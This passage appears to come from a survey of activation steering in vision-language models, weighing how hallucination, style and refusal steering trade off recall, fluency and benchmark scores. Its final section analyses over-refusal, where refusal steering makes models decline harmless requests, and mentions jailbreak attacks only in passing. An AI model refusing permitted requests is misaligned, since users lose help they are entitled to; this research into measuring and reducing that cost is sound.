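Caption length is a poor substitute for recall in measuring how much a steered model leaves out. AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions from 173 to 216 tokens, but recall fell by 1.8 points. CEI shortened them to 140 tokens with almost no change in recall.

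### How strong is the link?

Fazli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIR-S and recall, and of 0.70 between Hal and Cover on AMBER. Both correlations come from LLaVA-NeXT alone, and each is calculated from seven points, one for the unsteered model and one for each method. With so few points, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.96. Leaving out VCD lowers the CHAIR-S correlation to 0.47.

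Their full tables support the link better than these two numbers do. The same calculation on CHAIR gives 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER it gives 0.77 and 0.20. The link appears in five of six cases, all except InstructBLIP on AMBER.

Part of it, however, comes from methods that made hallucination worse. VCD and M3ID raised CHAIR-S on all three models and also raised recall on the two LLaVA models. This supports the view that models that generate more text make more errors, but it is weaker evidence that reducing errors must also reduce the information they provide.

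Fazli and colleagues write that only CAAC and CEI preserved recall while reducing hallucination, but they also write that no method achieved both fewer errors and more information. The second claim is not strictly true, because on LLaVA-NeXT CAAC lowered CHAIR-S from 33.0 to 30.0 and raised recall from 64.7 to 64.8. However, the gain in recall is too small to undermine the claim. The first claim is weaker because it holds only on LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC lost 5.2 points of recall and CEI lost 11.0, and on InstructBLIP they lost 2.9 and 6.5. Two members of the team also developed CAAC and CEI.

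AMBER provides two further exceptions, both on LLaVA-1.5. AFTER lowered Hal from 31.3 to 30.3 and raised Cover from 48.7 to 51.4, which the paper's appendix acknowledges. CAAC lowered Hal by 8.3 points and Cover by only 0.4. Such a large drop in Hal with so little loss of Cover is hard to explain by omission alone, at least for the objects on AMBER's lists.

Wang and colleagues also measured AFTER's effects. They report that it lowers LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 31.6 to 20.5 and barely changes Cover, which goes from 48.9 to 48.7. The two teams' results for this model are close without steering but differ by ten points with it. On InstructBLIP, Hal falls by a similar amount in both papers, 10.3 points in one and 10.6 in the other, but Cover rises by 0.1 in the developers' results and falls by 2.2 in the later test.

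Different settings could explain the gap. Fazli and colleagues used published default settings, with 64 heads and a strength of 7 for AFTER on every model. They describe this as standard out-of-the-box use, which is reasonable, but it tests each method at only one setting. Weaker steering might have kept more recall, and stronger steering might have removed more errors. AFTER also had an advantage on AMBER, since the team chose its heads and trained its adjustment network on AMBER data.

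The comparison table in *AFTER* includes another steering method, VTI, which edits both the vision encoder and the language model. Wang and colleagues found that VTI lowered Hal by 7.9 to 11.0 points and Cover by 0.5 to 2.1 points across three models. They found this small loss of coverage even though they had no evident reason to look for one.

Fazli and colleagues did not compare steering with simply cutting the unsteered captions short. Hallucinations often occur late in a long caption, so shortening it should also lower CHAIR. A prompt that asks the model to name only objects it is certain of might do the same. If either method matched steering's error rate at the same recall, the steering would have added no benefit.

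### Effects on perception, reasoning and mathematics

Fazli and colleagues used MMStar to see whether the methods damage other abilities. It has 250 four-option questions in each of six categories, so one question is worth 0.4 points in its category.

Fine-grained perception, which covers details such as small objects and exact counts, shows the most consistent loss. Across six methods and three models, 14 of the 18 combinations scored lower than the unsteered model. Only two gained more than one point. CEI on LLaVA-NeXT answered 3 more questions correctly, and M3ID on LLaVA-1.5 answered 11 more.

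The average change was small, though, at −1.5 points or about four questions. The 18 results are also not independent, because all six methods on a model are compared with the same unsteered run. If that run scored well by chance, all six would appear to do damage. Fazli and colleagues write that the methods systematically damage fine-grained perception. The direction of the results supports this claim, but chance could produce most of the individual losses.

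In other categories, gains and losses offset each other. The table gives the paper's two highlighted examples as the number of correct answers out of 250.

| Setting | Category | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTER on InstructBLIP | Coarse perception | 34.0 → 41.2 | 85 → 103 |
| AFTER on InstructBLIP | Mathematics | 30.8 → 26.4 | 77 → 66 |
| AGLA on LLaVA-1.5 | Mathematics | 19.6 → 26.0 | 49 → 65 |
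| AGLA on LLaVA-1.5 | Science and technology | 25.2 → 14.8 | 63 → 37 |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, or about 62 correct answers. LLaVA-1.5 started below that in mathematics, and AGLA's gain of 6.4 points only brought it up to the level of guessing. In science, the unsteered model scored no better than guessing, so it had no measurable knowledge to lose. The fall to 37 correct answers is too large to be bad luck. It more likely reflects a preference for certain letters, or replies that the scoring program couldn't read. We can therefore learn little about mathematics or science from these two changes.

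Another problem with AGLA's results is that its code by default draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities (sampling), while the unsteered models always took the most probable token (greedy decoding). Fazli and colleagues list this among minor deviations, but sampling alone can lower scores considerably.

The clearest damage comes from CEI on InstructBLIP. In logical reasoning, its correct answers fell from 87, above the guessing level, to 58, slightly below it. Over all 1,500 questions, InstructBLIP lost 56 correct answers with CEI, LLaVA-1.5 lost 21 and LLaVA-NeXT gained 3. Results were worse for models with a higher maximum blending strength, which was 0.40 for InstructBLIP, 0.25 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.17 for LLaVA-NeXT. This comparison can't establish a dose effect because the models themselves differ, but testing several strengths on one model would.

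AFTER did less harm, losing 7 answers on LLaVA-NeXT and 6 on LLaVA-1.5 and gaining 17 on InstructBLIP. All three totals are close to what chance could produce.

All three models date from 2023 or early 2024 and score only about a third on MMStar, which is so close to the guessing level that damage from steering may not have shown up in their scores. Newer models have more ability to lose, and these results can't show whether steering would reduce it.

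### How more "yes" answers can raise accuracy on POPE

Many studies of hallucination rely on POPE's yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The benchmark's three versions differ in which absent objects they use. The random version uses absent objects chosen at random, the popular version uses common ones, and the adversarial version uses objects that usually accompany what is in the picture.

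POPE uses yes-or-no questions, so a model can't improve its score by saying less. But if a model answers "no" too often, steering it towards "yes" raises accuracy even if the model gets no better at recognizing objects.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this on VCD with LLaVA-1.5. The model usually answers "no" when given VCD's noisy image, so subtracting those predictions pushes the final answer towards "yes", whatever the picture shows.

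They reported accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Since exactly half the objects are present, these two numbers also determine how many of the "yes" answers were right:

correct "yes" = (accuracy + "yes" share − 50) / 2

The rest of the "yes" answers are claims that an absent object is there. The last two columns of the table use this formula and count answers per 100 questions.

| Version | Method | "Yes" share | Accuracy | Correct "yes" | False "yes" |
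|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Unaltered | 39.2 | 87.1 | 38.15 | 1.05 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 46.4 | 88.6 | 42.50 | 3.90 |
| GQA, adversarial | Unaltered | 54.0 | 80.9 | 42.45 | 11.55 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 63.3 | 78.0 | 45.65 | 17.65 |

On the COCO questions, the unaltered model said "yes" too rarely, so the push toward "yes" raised accuracy by 1.5 points. But it also nearly quadrupled false claims that an object was present, the kind of error the method was meant to reduce. On GQA, a second image collection, the unaltered model already said "yes" too often, so the same push lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

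Yin, Si and Wang then built two crude baselines that can't improve vision. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random COCO questions, the second baseline scored 89.6 per cent, a point above VCD, and the first scored 87.6 per cent.

They also found that a filter in VCD produces much of its apparent gain when answers are sampled, as they are in some studies. Under sampling, a model that gives "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent still answers "yes" 8.8 per cent of the time. The filter discards any token whose probability is far below that of the most likely one. In this example it removes "yes", so the model always gives the correct answer, "no". The filter alone raised sampled accuracy on the popular GQA questions from 77.3 to 78.6 per cent, and the full method reached 78.7.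 On the random questions, the filter accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain.

When VCD and the baseline both used greedy decoding, VCD did worse than the baseline outside POPE. LLaVA-1.5 lost 85.2 of 1,475.1 points on the perception half of MME and 55.0 of 349.6 on the cognition half, and its CHAIR-S rose from 21.6 to 25.4. Fazli and colleagues later found changes in the same direction on all three of their models, which independently supports this result.

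VCD is not activation steering, so the finding may not apply to steering vectors, which could improve accuracy without shifting answers towards "yes". But checking for this shift requires no extra runs, because every POPE run already produces the numbers needed.

### What the developers of steering methods report

Yin and colleagues publish enough detail to run this check on Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering (DMAS), mentioned earlier in connection with text reading. DMAS adds two vectors to selected attention heads, one derived from true and false answers to the same question and the other from clean and noisy images. For POPE, the paper reports precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms.

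On the COCO questions, DMAS raised QwenVL's accuracy from 83.7 to 87.6 per cent. Recall rose from 72.7 to 87.3, but precision fell from 93.3 to 87.9. The unsteered model wrongly confirmed about 5 of every 100 absent objects, and the steered model about 12. For LLaVA-1.5, these false confirmations rose from about 10 to 13 per 100. On GQA, they fell from about 21 to 17 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 16 to 15 for QwenVL, while recall rose. Part of the gain on COCO therefore comes from a shift towards answering "yes", which does not explain the gain on GQA.

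Most of the 5.4-point gain reported for DMAS could come from a weak baseline. Yin and colleagues give 81.4 per cent for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 on the three COCO versions and 86.8 per cent with DMAS. Using greedy decoding, Yin, Si and Wang measured an average of 85.5 per cent for the same unsteered model, though prompts may differ between the two studies.

The headline gain from DMAS for LLaVA-1.5 is 94.66 points, from 565.33 to 659.99, on MME's existence, count, position and colour tasks. In an appendix that uses greedy decoding for both models, the unsteered model scores 604.99 and the steered score is unchanged, so the gain is 55.00 points. Each task has 60 questions on 30 images, and MME gives extra credit for answering both questions about an image correctly, so a mistake typically lowers the score by 5 points. The 55-point gain therefore corresponds to about 11 more correct answers out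 of 240, nearly all on position and colour.

The position task also shows that steering can damage one visual ability while the total score rises, so the total alone can hide the harm. DMAS keeps four truthfulness vectors, one for each group of similar questions, and uses the closest match for each new question. When Yin and colleagues combined the four into one fixed vector, QwenVL scored lower on position than it did without steering. With the matched vector, it scored 133.33, compared with 131.67 unsteered, a gain of about one question. ICT, the earlier steering method, reduced QwenVL's position score to 108.33 while raising its total from 587.33 to 606.66.

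DMAS lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S on captions from 51.0 to 30.8, but Yin and colleagues do not report recall. For AMBER, they report Hal but not Cover. The published scores therefore don't show whether the model became more accurate or just said less. The AMBER baseline is again high. Yin and colleagues report a Hal score of 47.7 for unsteered LLaVA-1.5, while the two teams that tested AFTER measured 31.3 and 31.6.

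DMAS also raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 52.8 to 62.3 per cent on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 43.4 to 56.0 per cent on ViQuAE, which asks about people and places in pictures. Neither dataset resembles the ones used to build the steering vectors. These gains make broad damage to question answering unlikely at the strength tested, but they don't rule out shorter or poorer captions.

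Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, do report recall. Their method asks the VLM for a caption, has an image generator draw that caption, and compares the drawing with the original photograph. If the caption mentioned a bird that wasn't there, the drawing will contain one. They then edit the image tokens at an early layer of the language model:

h′ = h + α f(original) − β f(drawing)

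Here f turns an image into the vectors that the language model receives. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 53.0 to 47.8 and recall fell from 81.0 to 80.1, the smallest recall loss among the methods compared. The benefit is also modest, about 1.5 fewer invented objects for 0.9 fewer real objects per 100.

The small loss depends on the chosen strength. The next table shows what happened when Shi and colleagues varied α and β together.

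| α = β | CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 81.0 |
| 0.09 | 51.8 | 80.2 |
| 0.10 | 47.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.11 | 42.4 | 77.5 |
| 0.12 | 40.2 | 76.0 |

They report their main results at 0.10, just before recall starts to fall faster. At 0.12 the method removes more than twice as much hallucination and lowers recall by 5 points, about as much as CAAC did for the same model in the later comparison. The "smallest recall drop" therefore depends on the setting as much as on the method.

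It also doesn't carry over to every model. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-S fell from 22.4 to 6.6, but captions shrank from 168 to 120 tokens and recall fell from 64.4 to 60.2. Shi and colleagues nevertheless write that the gains across models don't sacrifice length or informativeness. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share free of hallucination, hides both changes. It rose only from 0.736 to 0.738 because the large drop in hallucination and the clear loss of recall nearly cancel.

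One of their tests deserves wider use. They applied the edit to captions that contained no hallucination, so any change was a side effect. Recall fell by 2 points on both LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-8B, stayed level on LLaVA-NeXT and rose by 1 point on InstructBLIP.

In the later *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026), the same three researchers replace the separate edit for each picture with one vector for all of them. They train the vector on a single example and call the method OSGA. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S fell from 53.0 to 28.8 and recall from 81.0 to 77.3. By the rough estimate, that is about 6.7 fewer invented objects for 3.7 fewer real ones, a better trade than CEI or AFTER achieved on the same model. The comparison is loose because CHAIR scores depend on the set-up. In four of these papers, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 has CHAIR-S scores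 of 46.6, 51.0, 53.0 and 21.6, probably mostly because caption length and decoding differ.

OSGA raised the MME score on existence, count, position and colour from 643.3 to 699.5, with gains on all four tasks. These tasks test for hallucination, so the gains don't rule out losses in mathematics or logical reasoning, where CEI's losses were clearest.

The choice of training example strongly affected recall. Shi and colleagues normally pick an example on which the model's answers vary widely in quality. When they instead trained one vector on each of ten randomly chosen examples, CHAIR-S averaged 24.6, slightly better than the 25.8 from repeated runs with the selected example, but recall averaged 67.4 instead of 77.6. Anyone who ranked the vectors by CHAIR-S alone would have chosen the random examples and ended up with a model that leaves out about a third of the objects in the picture.

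## Steering style and topic: effects on fluency and answer quality

Unlike answers on a hallucination benchmark, which can be compared with a list of the objects in the picture, a cheerful caption or a story with a given theme has no answer key. Researchers who steer tone, topic or point of view therefore have to judge the text itself, using perplexity, repetition, length, scores from a judge model and human ratings. A steered model can do well on most of these measures even when its text doesn't match the picture.

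### Perplexity, repetition and length

To measure a caption's perplexity, researchers usually pass it to a separate, unsteered language model and record the probability p that this model gives to each of the caption's N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the second model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In the joy experiment described earlier, perplexity instead measured how well the steered model predicted ordinary text.

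In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity this way for LLaDA-V, a VLM that fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. They held the activation steering fixed and changed only which provisional words the model made permanent first. Favouring words that served the target raised both the target score and the perplexity. Fluency therefore depends on which words become permanent first as well as on steering strength.

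Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some text-only models produced loops such as "contentment contentment", which had low perplexity because a repeated word is easy to predict. Good text can also have high perplexity, since a poetic caption is less predictable than a plain one but may be just as well written.

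A repetition score detects such loops by counting how many four-token sequences have already appeared in the text, though it would miss a string of unrelated words. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, give an example from PAI, a method that increases attention to the image. PAI's caption of a bathroom used the same left-and-right phrase for the sinks and then for the toilets, and scored 0.17, compared with about 0.01 for the unaltered model.

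Answer length helps detect empty and runaway answers but little else. *VISPA* (2026), a text-only study, reports length, repetition, gibberish rate and perplexity together, which is sensible because each can miss problems that another detects. None of these four metrics uses the image, so they can't measure whether an answer matches it.

### Fluent answers about the wrong picture

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT from one kind of object towards another with 50 vectors, each made from a random pair of image classes. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how far each answer had moved and how coherent it was. Given a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. This counts as a success because the aim was to change what the model reported seeing. If the aim had been a friendlier tone, the same caption would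 have been a serious error despite its high coherence score.

Human raters largely agreed with the judge about coherence, but Rajaram and colleagues had asked them which of two answers was more grammatical. The agreement supports using the judge to measure grammar but doesn't show that it can detect false descriptions. The researchers also set all image tokens to zero at different layers and found that doing so after layer 12 barely affected coherence. They conclude that the image information has moved into the text tokens by then. That may be right, but the coherence score is weak evidence for this conclusion because a model can still write good sentences after losing the image information.

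Open-ended questions graded by a judge can reveal losses that multiple-choice tests miss. Jana and colleagues developed BRACS, which monitors how strongly the model attends to the image. When attention falls below a threshold, BRACS adds the smallest vector that would restore it. They compared BRACS with four other methods for reducing hallucination on two VLMs. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers to 60 open-ended questions, all ten combinations of method and model scored below the unaltered model. On MMBench, which has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions, no score changed by more than 1.04 points.

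| Model | Method | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | BRACS | 58.2 → 54.8 | 72.72 → 72.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PAI | 58.2 → 54.5 | 72.72 → 72.63 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | BRACS | 65.5 → 62.8 | 75.26 → 75.12 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | SPIN | 65.5 → 50.5 | 75.26 → 74.22 |

Jana and colleagues claim that BRACS matches or improves performance on four general benchmarks, including LLaVA-Bench. In their own results, however, BRACS lowers the LLaVA-Bench score by about 3 points, though with 60 questions a loss of that size could be chance. SPIN, which suppresses some attention heads, lowers the score by 15 points, which is less likely to be chance.

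### SteerVLM and its judge

SteerVLM, the gated method introduced earlier, steers the point of view in a caption or story. The user supplies a target belief, such as "Bright colors are energizing", and its converse, "Bright colors are overwhelming". The module computes what to change by comparing the model's current activation with the activations for these two prompts and with the activation the model would have had without steering.

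Sivakumar and colleagues use one module for every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, and training determines how strongly it acts at each layer. The module has about 10 million parameters, or 0.14 per cent of the model's size. To train it, they built a dataset called VNIA from 61,391 images, with answers generated by a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They also used Qwen to judge whether each picture could plausibly fit the belief paired with it, and dropped the pairs it rated too difficult. The test therefore probably leaves out the pictures where steering would distort the description most.

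The judge marks each answer pass or fail on ten criteria, and the score is the share passed. Most of the criteria concern the belief, such as whether the answer conveys it without stating it. Only one covers clarity and coherence, so a steered model could fail it every time and still score 0.9. Two others cover whether the answer avoids unsupported assumptions and whether it describes only what is visible. But the judge's prompt lists the two beliefs, the task and the answer as inputs, and no image, so a judge with only those inputs can't tell whether the answer describes objects that aren't there.

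On the test set of 384 samples, SteerVLM scored 0.78, while asking for the belief in a prompt scored 0.57. Without the gate, SteerVLM scored 0. In a separate comparison with earlier steering methods, using five pairs of beliefs and 20 samples for each, SteerVLM scored 0.71 and the best earlier method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), scored 0.57. SteerVLM clearly changes what the captions express, but the results include no unsteered model and no separate coherence score, so we can't calculate how much steering reduced fluency.

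The judge may also favour SteerVLM. Qwen generated the training answers under instructions that resemble the judge's criteria, including one to hedge with words such as "possibly". SteerVLM could therefore learn to answer in a form that the judge scores highly. Qwen also judged the 384 samples. For the comparison with earlier methods, the paper names o4-mini as the judge in one place and Qwen in another.

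### What human raters noticed

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most evaluations of steering rely on automated scores. Sivakumar and colleagues, however, ran a blind human evaluation on two of the five belief pairs, using the same ten criteria. The table compares the human ratings with the judge's average for those two pairs, converted to a scale of 0 to 10.

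| Method | Judge model | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| SteerVLM | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| CAA | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Act-Add | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| ACT | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| MLLM Steering | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| ML-ACT | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The human raters and the judge both put SteerVLM first and CAA second, but they disagree most about the methods that failed. MLLM Steering often returned empty strings, and ML-ACT sometimes produced numerical errors or degenerate answers. The human raters gave ML-ACT 1.7, while the judge gave it 4.6. One possible reason is that an empty answer technically meets several of the criteria, since it mentions no opposing view, makes no unsupported assumptions and doesn't restate the belief. A judge's total score can therefore make useless output look mediocre.

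The human evaluation was probably small, because every average for a single belief pair is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with as few as five ratings. On the volunteering pair, SteerVLM led CAA by only 6.2 to 6.0.

### Does SteerVLM preserve other abilities?

Sivakumar and colleagues' only evidence on steering strength is one story about a Ferris wheel, with versions at strengths of 0, 1.0 and 1.5. The language becomes more flowery, and at 1.5 the colours are "dancing in the sky like a symphony of happiness", but the text is still grammatical. They give no scores at these strengths and no example above 1.5, so we can't tell from their results where fluency begins to fall or how much a stronger effect would degrade the output.

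The SteerVLM paper also claims that its method preserves performance on off-target tasks, citing a rise in accuracy from 84.5 to 86.4 per cent on a set of POPE questions. But for this test, the model was steered towards prompts such as "describes only visible elements" and away from "describes elements not present". Avoiding hallucination was therefore the target behaviour, so the gain can't show how steering towards cheerful captions affects object recognition. Keeping the "bright colors" prompts on while the model answered the POPE questions would have tested that.

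One of the paper's examples suggests that the test is worth running. It steers a description of a heart-shaped flower arrangement towards the belief that many plants make a home welcoming. SteerVLM's answer mentions "lush greenery", a guitar and a violin, but not flowers. Every other method that produced a readable answer mentioned flowers and a guitar, but no violin. A single caption proves little, but a judge without the image would miss this kind of error.

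The results for CAA are another reason to test vision separately. CAA came second for style, but when Sivakumar and colleagues used it to reduce hallucination, the model's accuracy on the same POPE questions fell from 84.5 to 56.2 per cent, not far above guessing. That vector was different from the ones used for style, so the style vectors may do less harm, but the style ratings can't show whether they do.

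### One vector for every input, or one for each

In *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025), the steering vector depends on the question and the picture. For each training example, the researchers append a desired ending and an undesired one, then subtract the activations to get a vector for that example. At test time they don't know the right ending, so a small network g predicts the vector from c, the activation at the end of the question:

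h′ = h + α g(c)

The method, called L2S, adds the predicted vector to every generated token of LLaVA-1.5 at one middle layer. Its baselines are the average of all the training vectors and a random vector of similar size. The table gives accuracy on POPE's three versions.

| Steering | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Random vector | 83.7 | 80.1 | 71.2 |
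| Mean vector | 83.5 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| L2S | 87.7 | 83.8 | 79.2 |

The mean vector lowered accuracy on all three versions and did slightly worse than the random vector on two of them. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the vectors differ so much between questions that their average is of little use. Each version has about 600 test questions, so differences of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance. The comparison still shows that L2S's gain comes from matching the vector to the input, since vectors of similar size that weren't matched to the input didn't help.

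The reported F1 scores can't show whether L2S merely shifted answers towards "yes". All but one equal 2a / (1 + a) to within rounding, where a is the accuracy, so they add no information beyond accuracy.

To measure answer quality, Parekh and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 500 photographs, each with a steered and an unsteered caption. It chose the steered caption 64.2 per cent of the time. Average length was nearly the same, 78.8 with steering and 79.6 without, and object recall rose slightly with steering, so greater length or caution doesn't explain the preference. They asked Gemini to judge relevance, hallucination and detail, but not fluency, and they report no such comparison for the mean or the random vector.

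In a second test, which steered the model towards safe answers, Gemini rated relevance and coherence together from 0 to 9. The unsteered model scored 6.92, the mean vector 6.61, L2S 6.56 and the random vector 6.36. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because Parekh and colleagues chose each method's steering strength so that quality fell by less than 10 per cent. The 0.36-point loss for L2S was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but there may still be a small real loss. The combined score also doesn't show whether relevance or coherence fell. For example, one steered answer in their appendix is safe and readable but unrelated to the picture.

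### The strength at which answers break down

In the safety experiment, Parekh and colleagues tested L2S at strengths from 0 to 3. Quality stayed reasonable below about 2.5 and then worsened, and they chose 2.2. On POPE, they varied the strength of the vectors that L2S learns to predict. Above 1, the answers stopped following the expected form of "yes" or "no" and then a description, so the scoring program found fewer correct answers in the first 20 tokens. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the change in format. The limits of 1 and 2.5 aren't directly comparable because the two sets of vectors differ, but they show that a safe strength for one task may be too high for another.

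*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) reports caption perplexity at each steering strength. Agate steered the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.6-7B on ambiguous drawings, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, to change which interpretation the caption names. He accepted a strength only if the caption's perplexity was at most 1.2 times that of the unsteered caption. The table gives this ratio at the three highest strengths.

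| Steered towards | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Rabbit | 1.19 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Hidden face | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Young woman | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Steering towards the duck exceeded the limit at a strength of 8 and didn't help at any strength, because 11 of the 12 captions already named a duck. Steering towards the rabbit failed the test at 8 but passed at 16, although both strengths produced four rabbit captions out of 12. The drop from 1.44 at 8 to 1.06 at 16 could be chance in so few captions, or the text at 16 could be more repetitive and so easier to predict. A repetition score would help distinguish these explanations, but Agate doesn't report one.

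## Steering towards refusal: the cost to harmless requests

Several research teams steer VLMs to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones that get past safety training (jailbreaks). The same steering can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. It is easier to tell whether a model refused a request than whether it wrote a caption well.

The simplest method adds a refusal vector r, usually the average difference in activations between refusing and complying, at a constant strength. This moves harmless requests as far as harmful ones, but the effect depends on how close a request already was to being refused. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation reaches 5 along r. A harmless request about a photo of a dog scores 0, one about a photo of a knife on a kitchen counter scores 3.5, and a disguised harmful request scores 4. Adding 2 moves the harmful request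 to 6, so the model refuses it, as intended. But the knife request moves to 5.5, so the model refuses that too. The dog request moves only to 2 and still gets a normal answer, so a test set containing only requests like it would not detect the wrongful refusals.

### Two measures of the cost

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Unsteered models also over-refuse, so the collateral loss is the rise in this rate after steering.

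The other measure is a utility score, the score on an ordinary benchmark such as MM-Vet. Refusals and mistakes both lower this score, so a drop doesn't show which became more common. The over-refusal rate doesn't count mistakes, so a model that answers every harmless request incorrectly still has a rate of zero.

Counting refusals is also error-prone. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal on the harmless part of VLGuard, a safety dataset of images and questions, by searching responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which also occur in helpful answers, so the paper presents its rates as upper bounds. The true rates could still be higher, because the search misses any refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

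In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had both people and a language model count refusals. The people counted refusals on 6.0 per cent of the mathematics questions that one steered VLM, Idefics3, should have answered, while the language model counted them on 11.5 per cent. The language model was instructed to count "I cannot see" as a refusal, although a VLM may also say this because the image doesn't contain the answer.

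### ASTRA: a push that depends on the input

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, tried to avoid the cost of a constant push with a method called ASTRA. It steers away from a harmful direction v instead of towards refusal, though the result is often a refusal. They derive v from 16 manipulated images, by comparing the activations with and without the parts of each image most responsible for harmful answers. At each generated token, ASTRA then computes

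h′ = h − α · max(0, cos(h − h₀, v)) · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The reference point h₀ is an average activation for ordinary images. The push is zero if the activation, measured from h₀, has no positive component along v.

Because α is large, the gate allows substantial steering even when the cosine is small. Wang and colleagues set α to 7 for Qwen2-VL, so a cosine of 0.05 produces a push 35 per cent as long as the activation. The steering also depends heavily on h₀, an average taken over 21 photographs, all paired with the question "What is the image about?" A request to read an invoice or solve a geometry problem could lie far from that average for reasons unrelated to harm.

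The tests on harmless requests used 100 questions from MM-Vet, 200 from MMBench and the 250 safe questions from XSTest. The XSTest questions sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. The table gives scores before and after steering, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.40 → 20.62 | 35.90 → 35.82 | 87.6 → 87.6 |
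| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.62 → 30.55 | 72.94 → 73.23 | 98.0 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.13 → 48.66 | 78.00 → 78.69 | 73.6 → 74.0 |

The largest loss, 2.07 points for LLaVA on MM-Vet, equals about two questions, and the changes on XSTest are one or two questions at most. The results therefore show no clear damage, though a loss of several points could have gone undetected. Wang and colleagues chose α using separate validation questions, which avoids the selection problem that affects the text-reading experiments.

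They also compared ASTRA with constant steering at several strengths on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. Constant steering reduced toxic answers too, but it lowered MM-Vet scores, which ASTRA largely preserved. This is good evidence that much of the capability loss came from steering constantly, at least on ordinary questions.

### SafeSteer: a classifier decides the direction

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, compute a separate vector for each request. They run the model with and without a safety reminder, such as a phrase beginning "As an AI assistant", and subtract the activations. They then strengthen the part of this difference that lies along a few main directions, learned from earlier examples, and weaken the rest. A small classifier estimates the probability p that the request is harmful, which sets the strength:

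α = α₀(2p − 1)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

For LLaVA-1.5, α₀ is 1. If p is 0.95, the push towards safety is 90 per cent as long as the activation. If p is 0.05, the push is just as long but in the opposite direction. It is near zero only when the classifier is unsure. SafeSteer therefore steers the model away from caution on harmless requests, which Zeng and colleagues intend to make answers more informative.

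They tested 40 harmful samples, each in its plain form and under seven attacks, for a total of 320 test cases. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers in 201 cases without steering and 19 with it. To measure capability loss, they used MM-Vet and reported scores for separate abilities, which few of these studies do. They also tested ASTRA on the same three models, all with about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Method | Total | Reading text | Spatial | Mathematics |
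|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unsteered | 28.1 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ASTRA | 25.3 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SafeSteer | 29.8 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 11.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Unsteered | 23.3 | 18.9 | 20.5 | 14.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | ASTRA | 19.7 | 15.1 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | SafeSteer | 23.0 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Unsteered | 52.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | ASTRA | 50.1 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 45.4 |
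| Qwen2.5-VL | SafeSteer | 52.5 | 50.3 | 46.9 | 53.1 |

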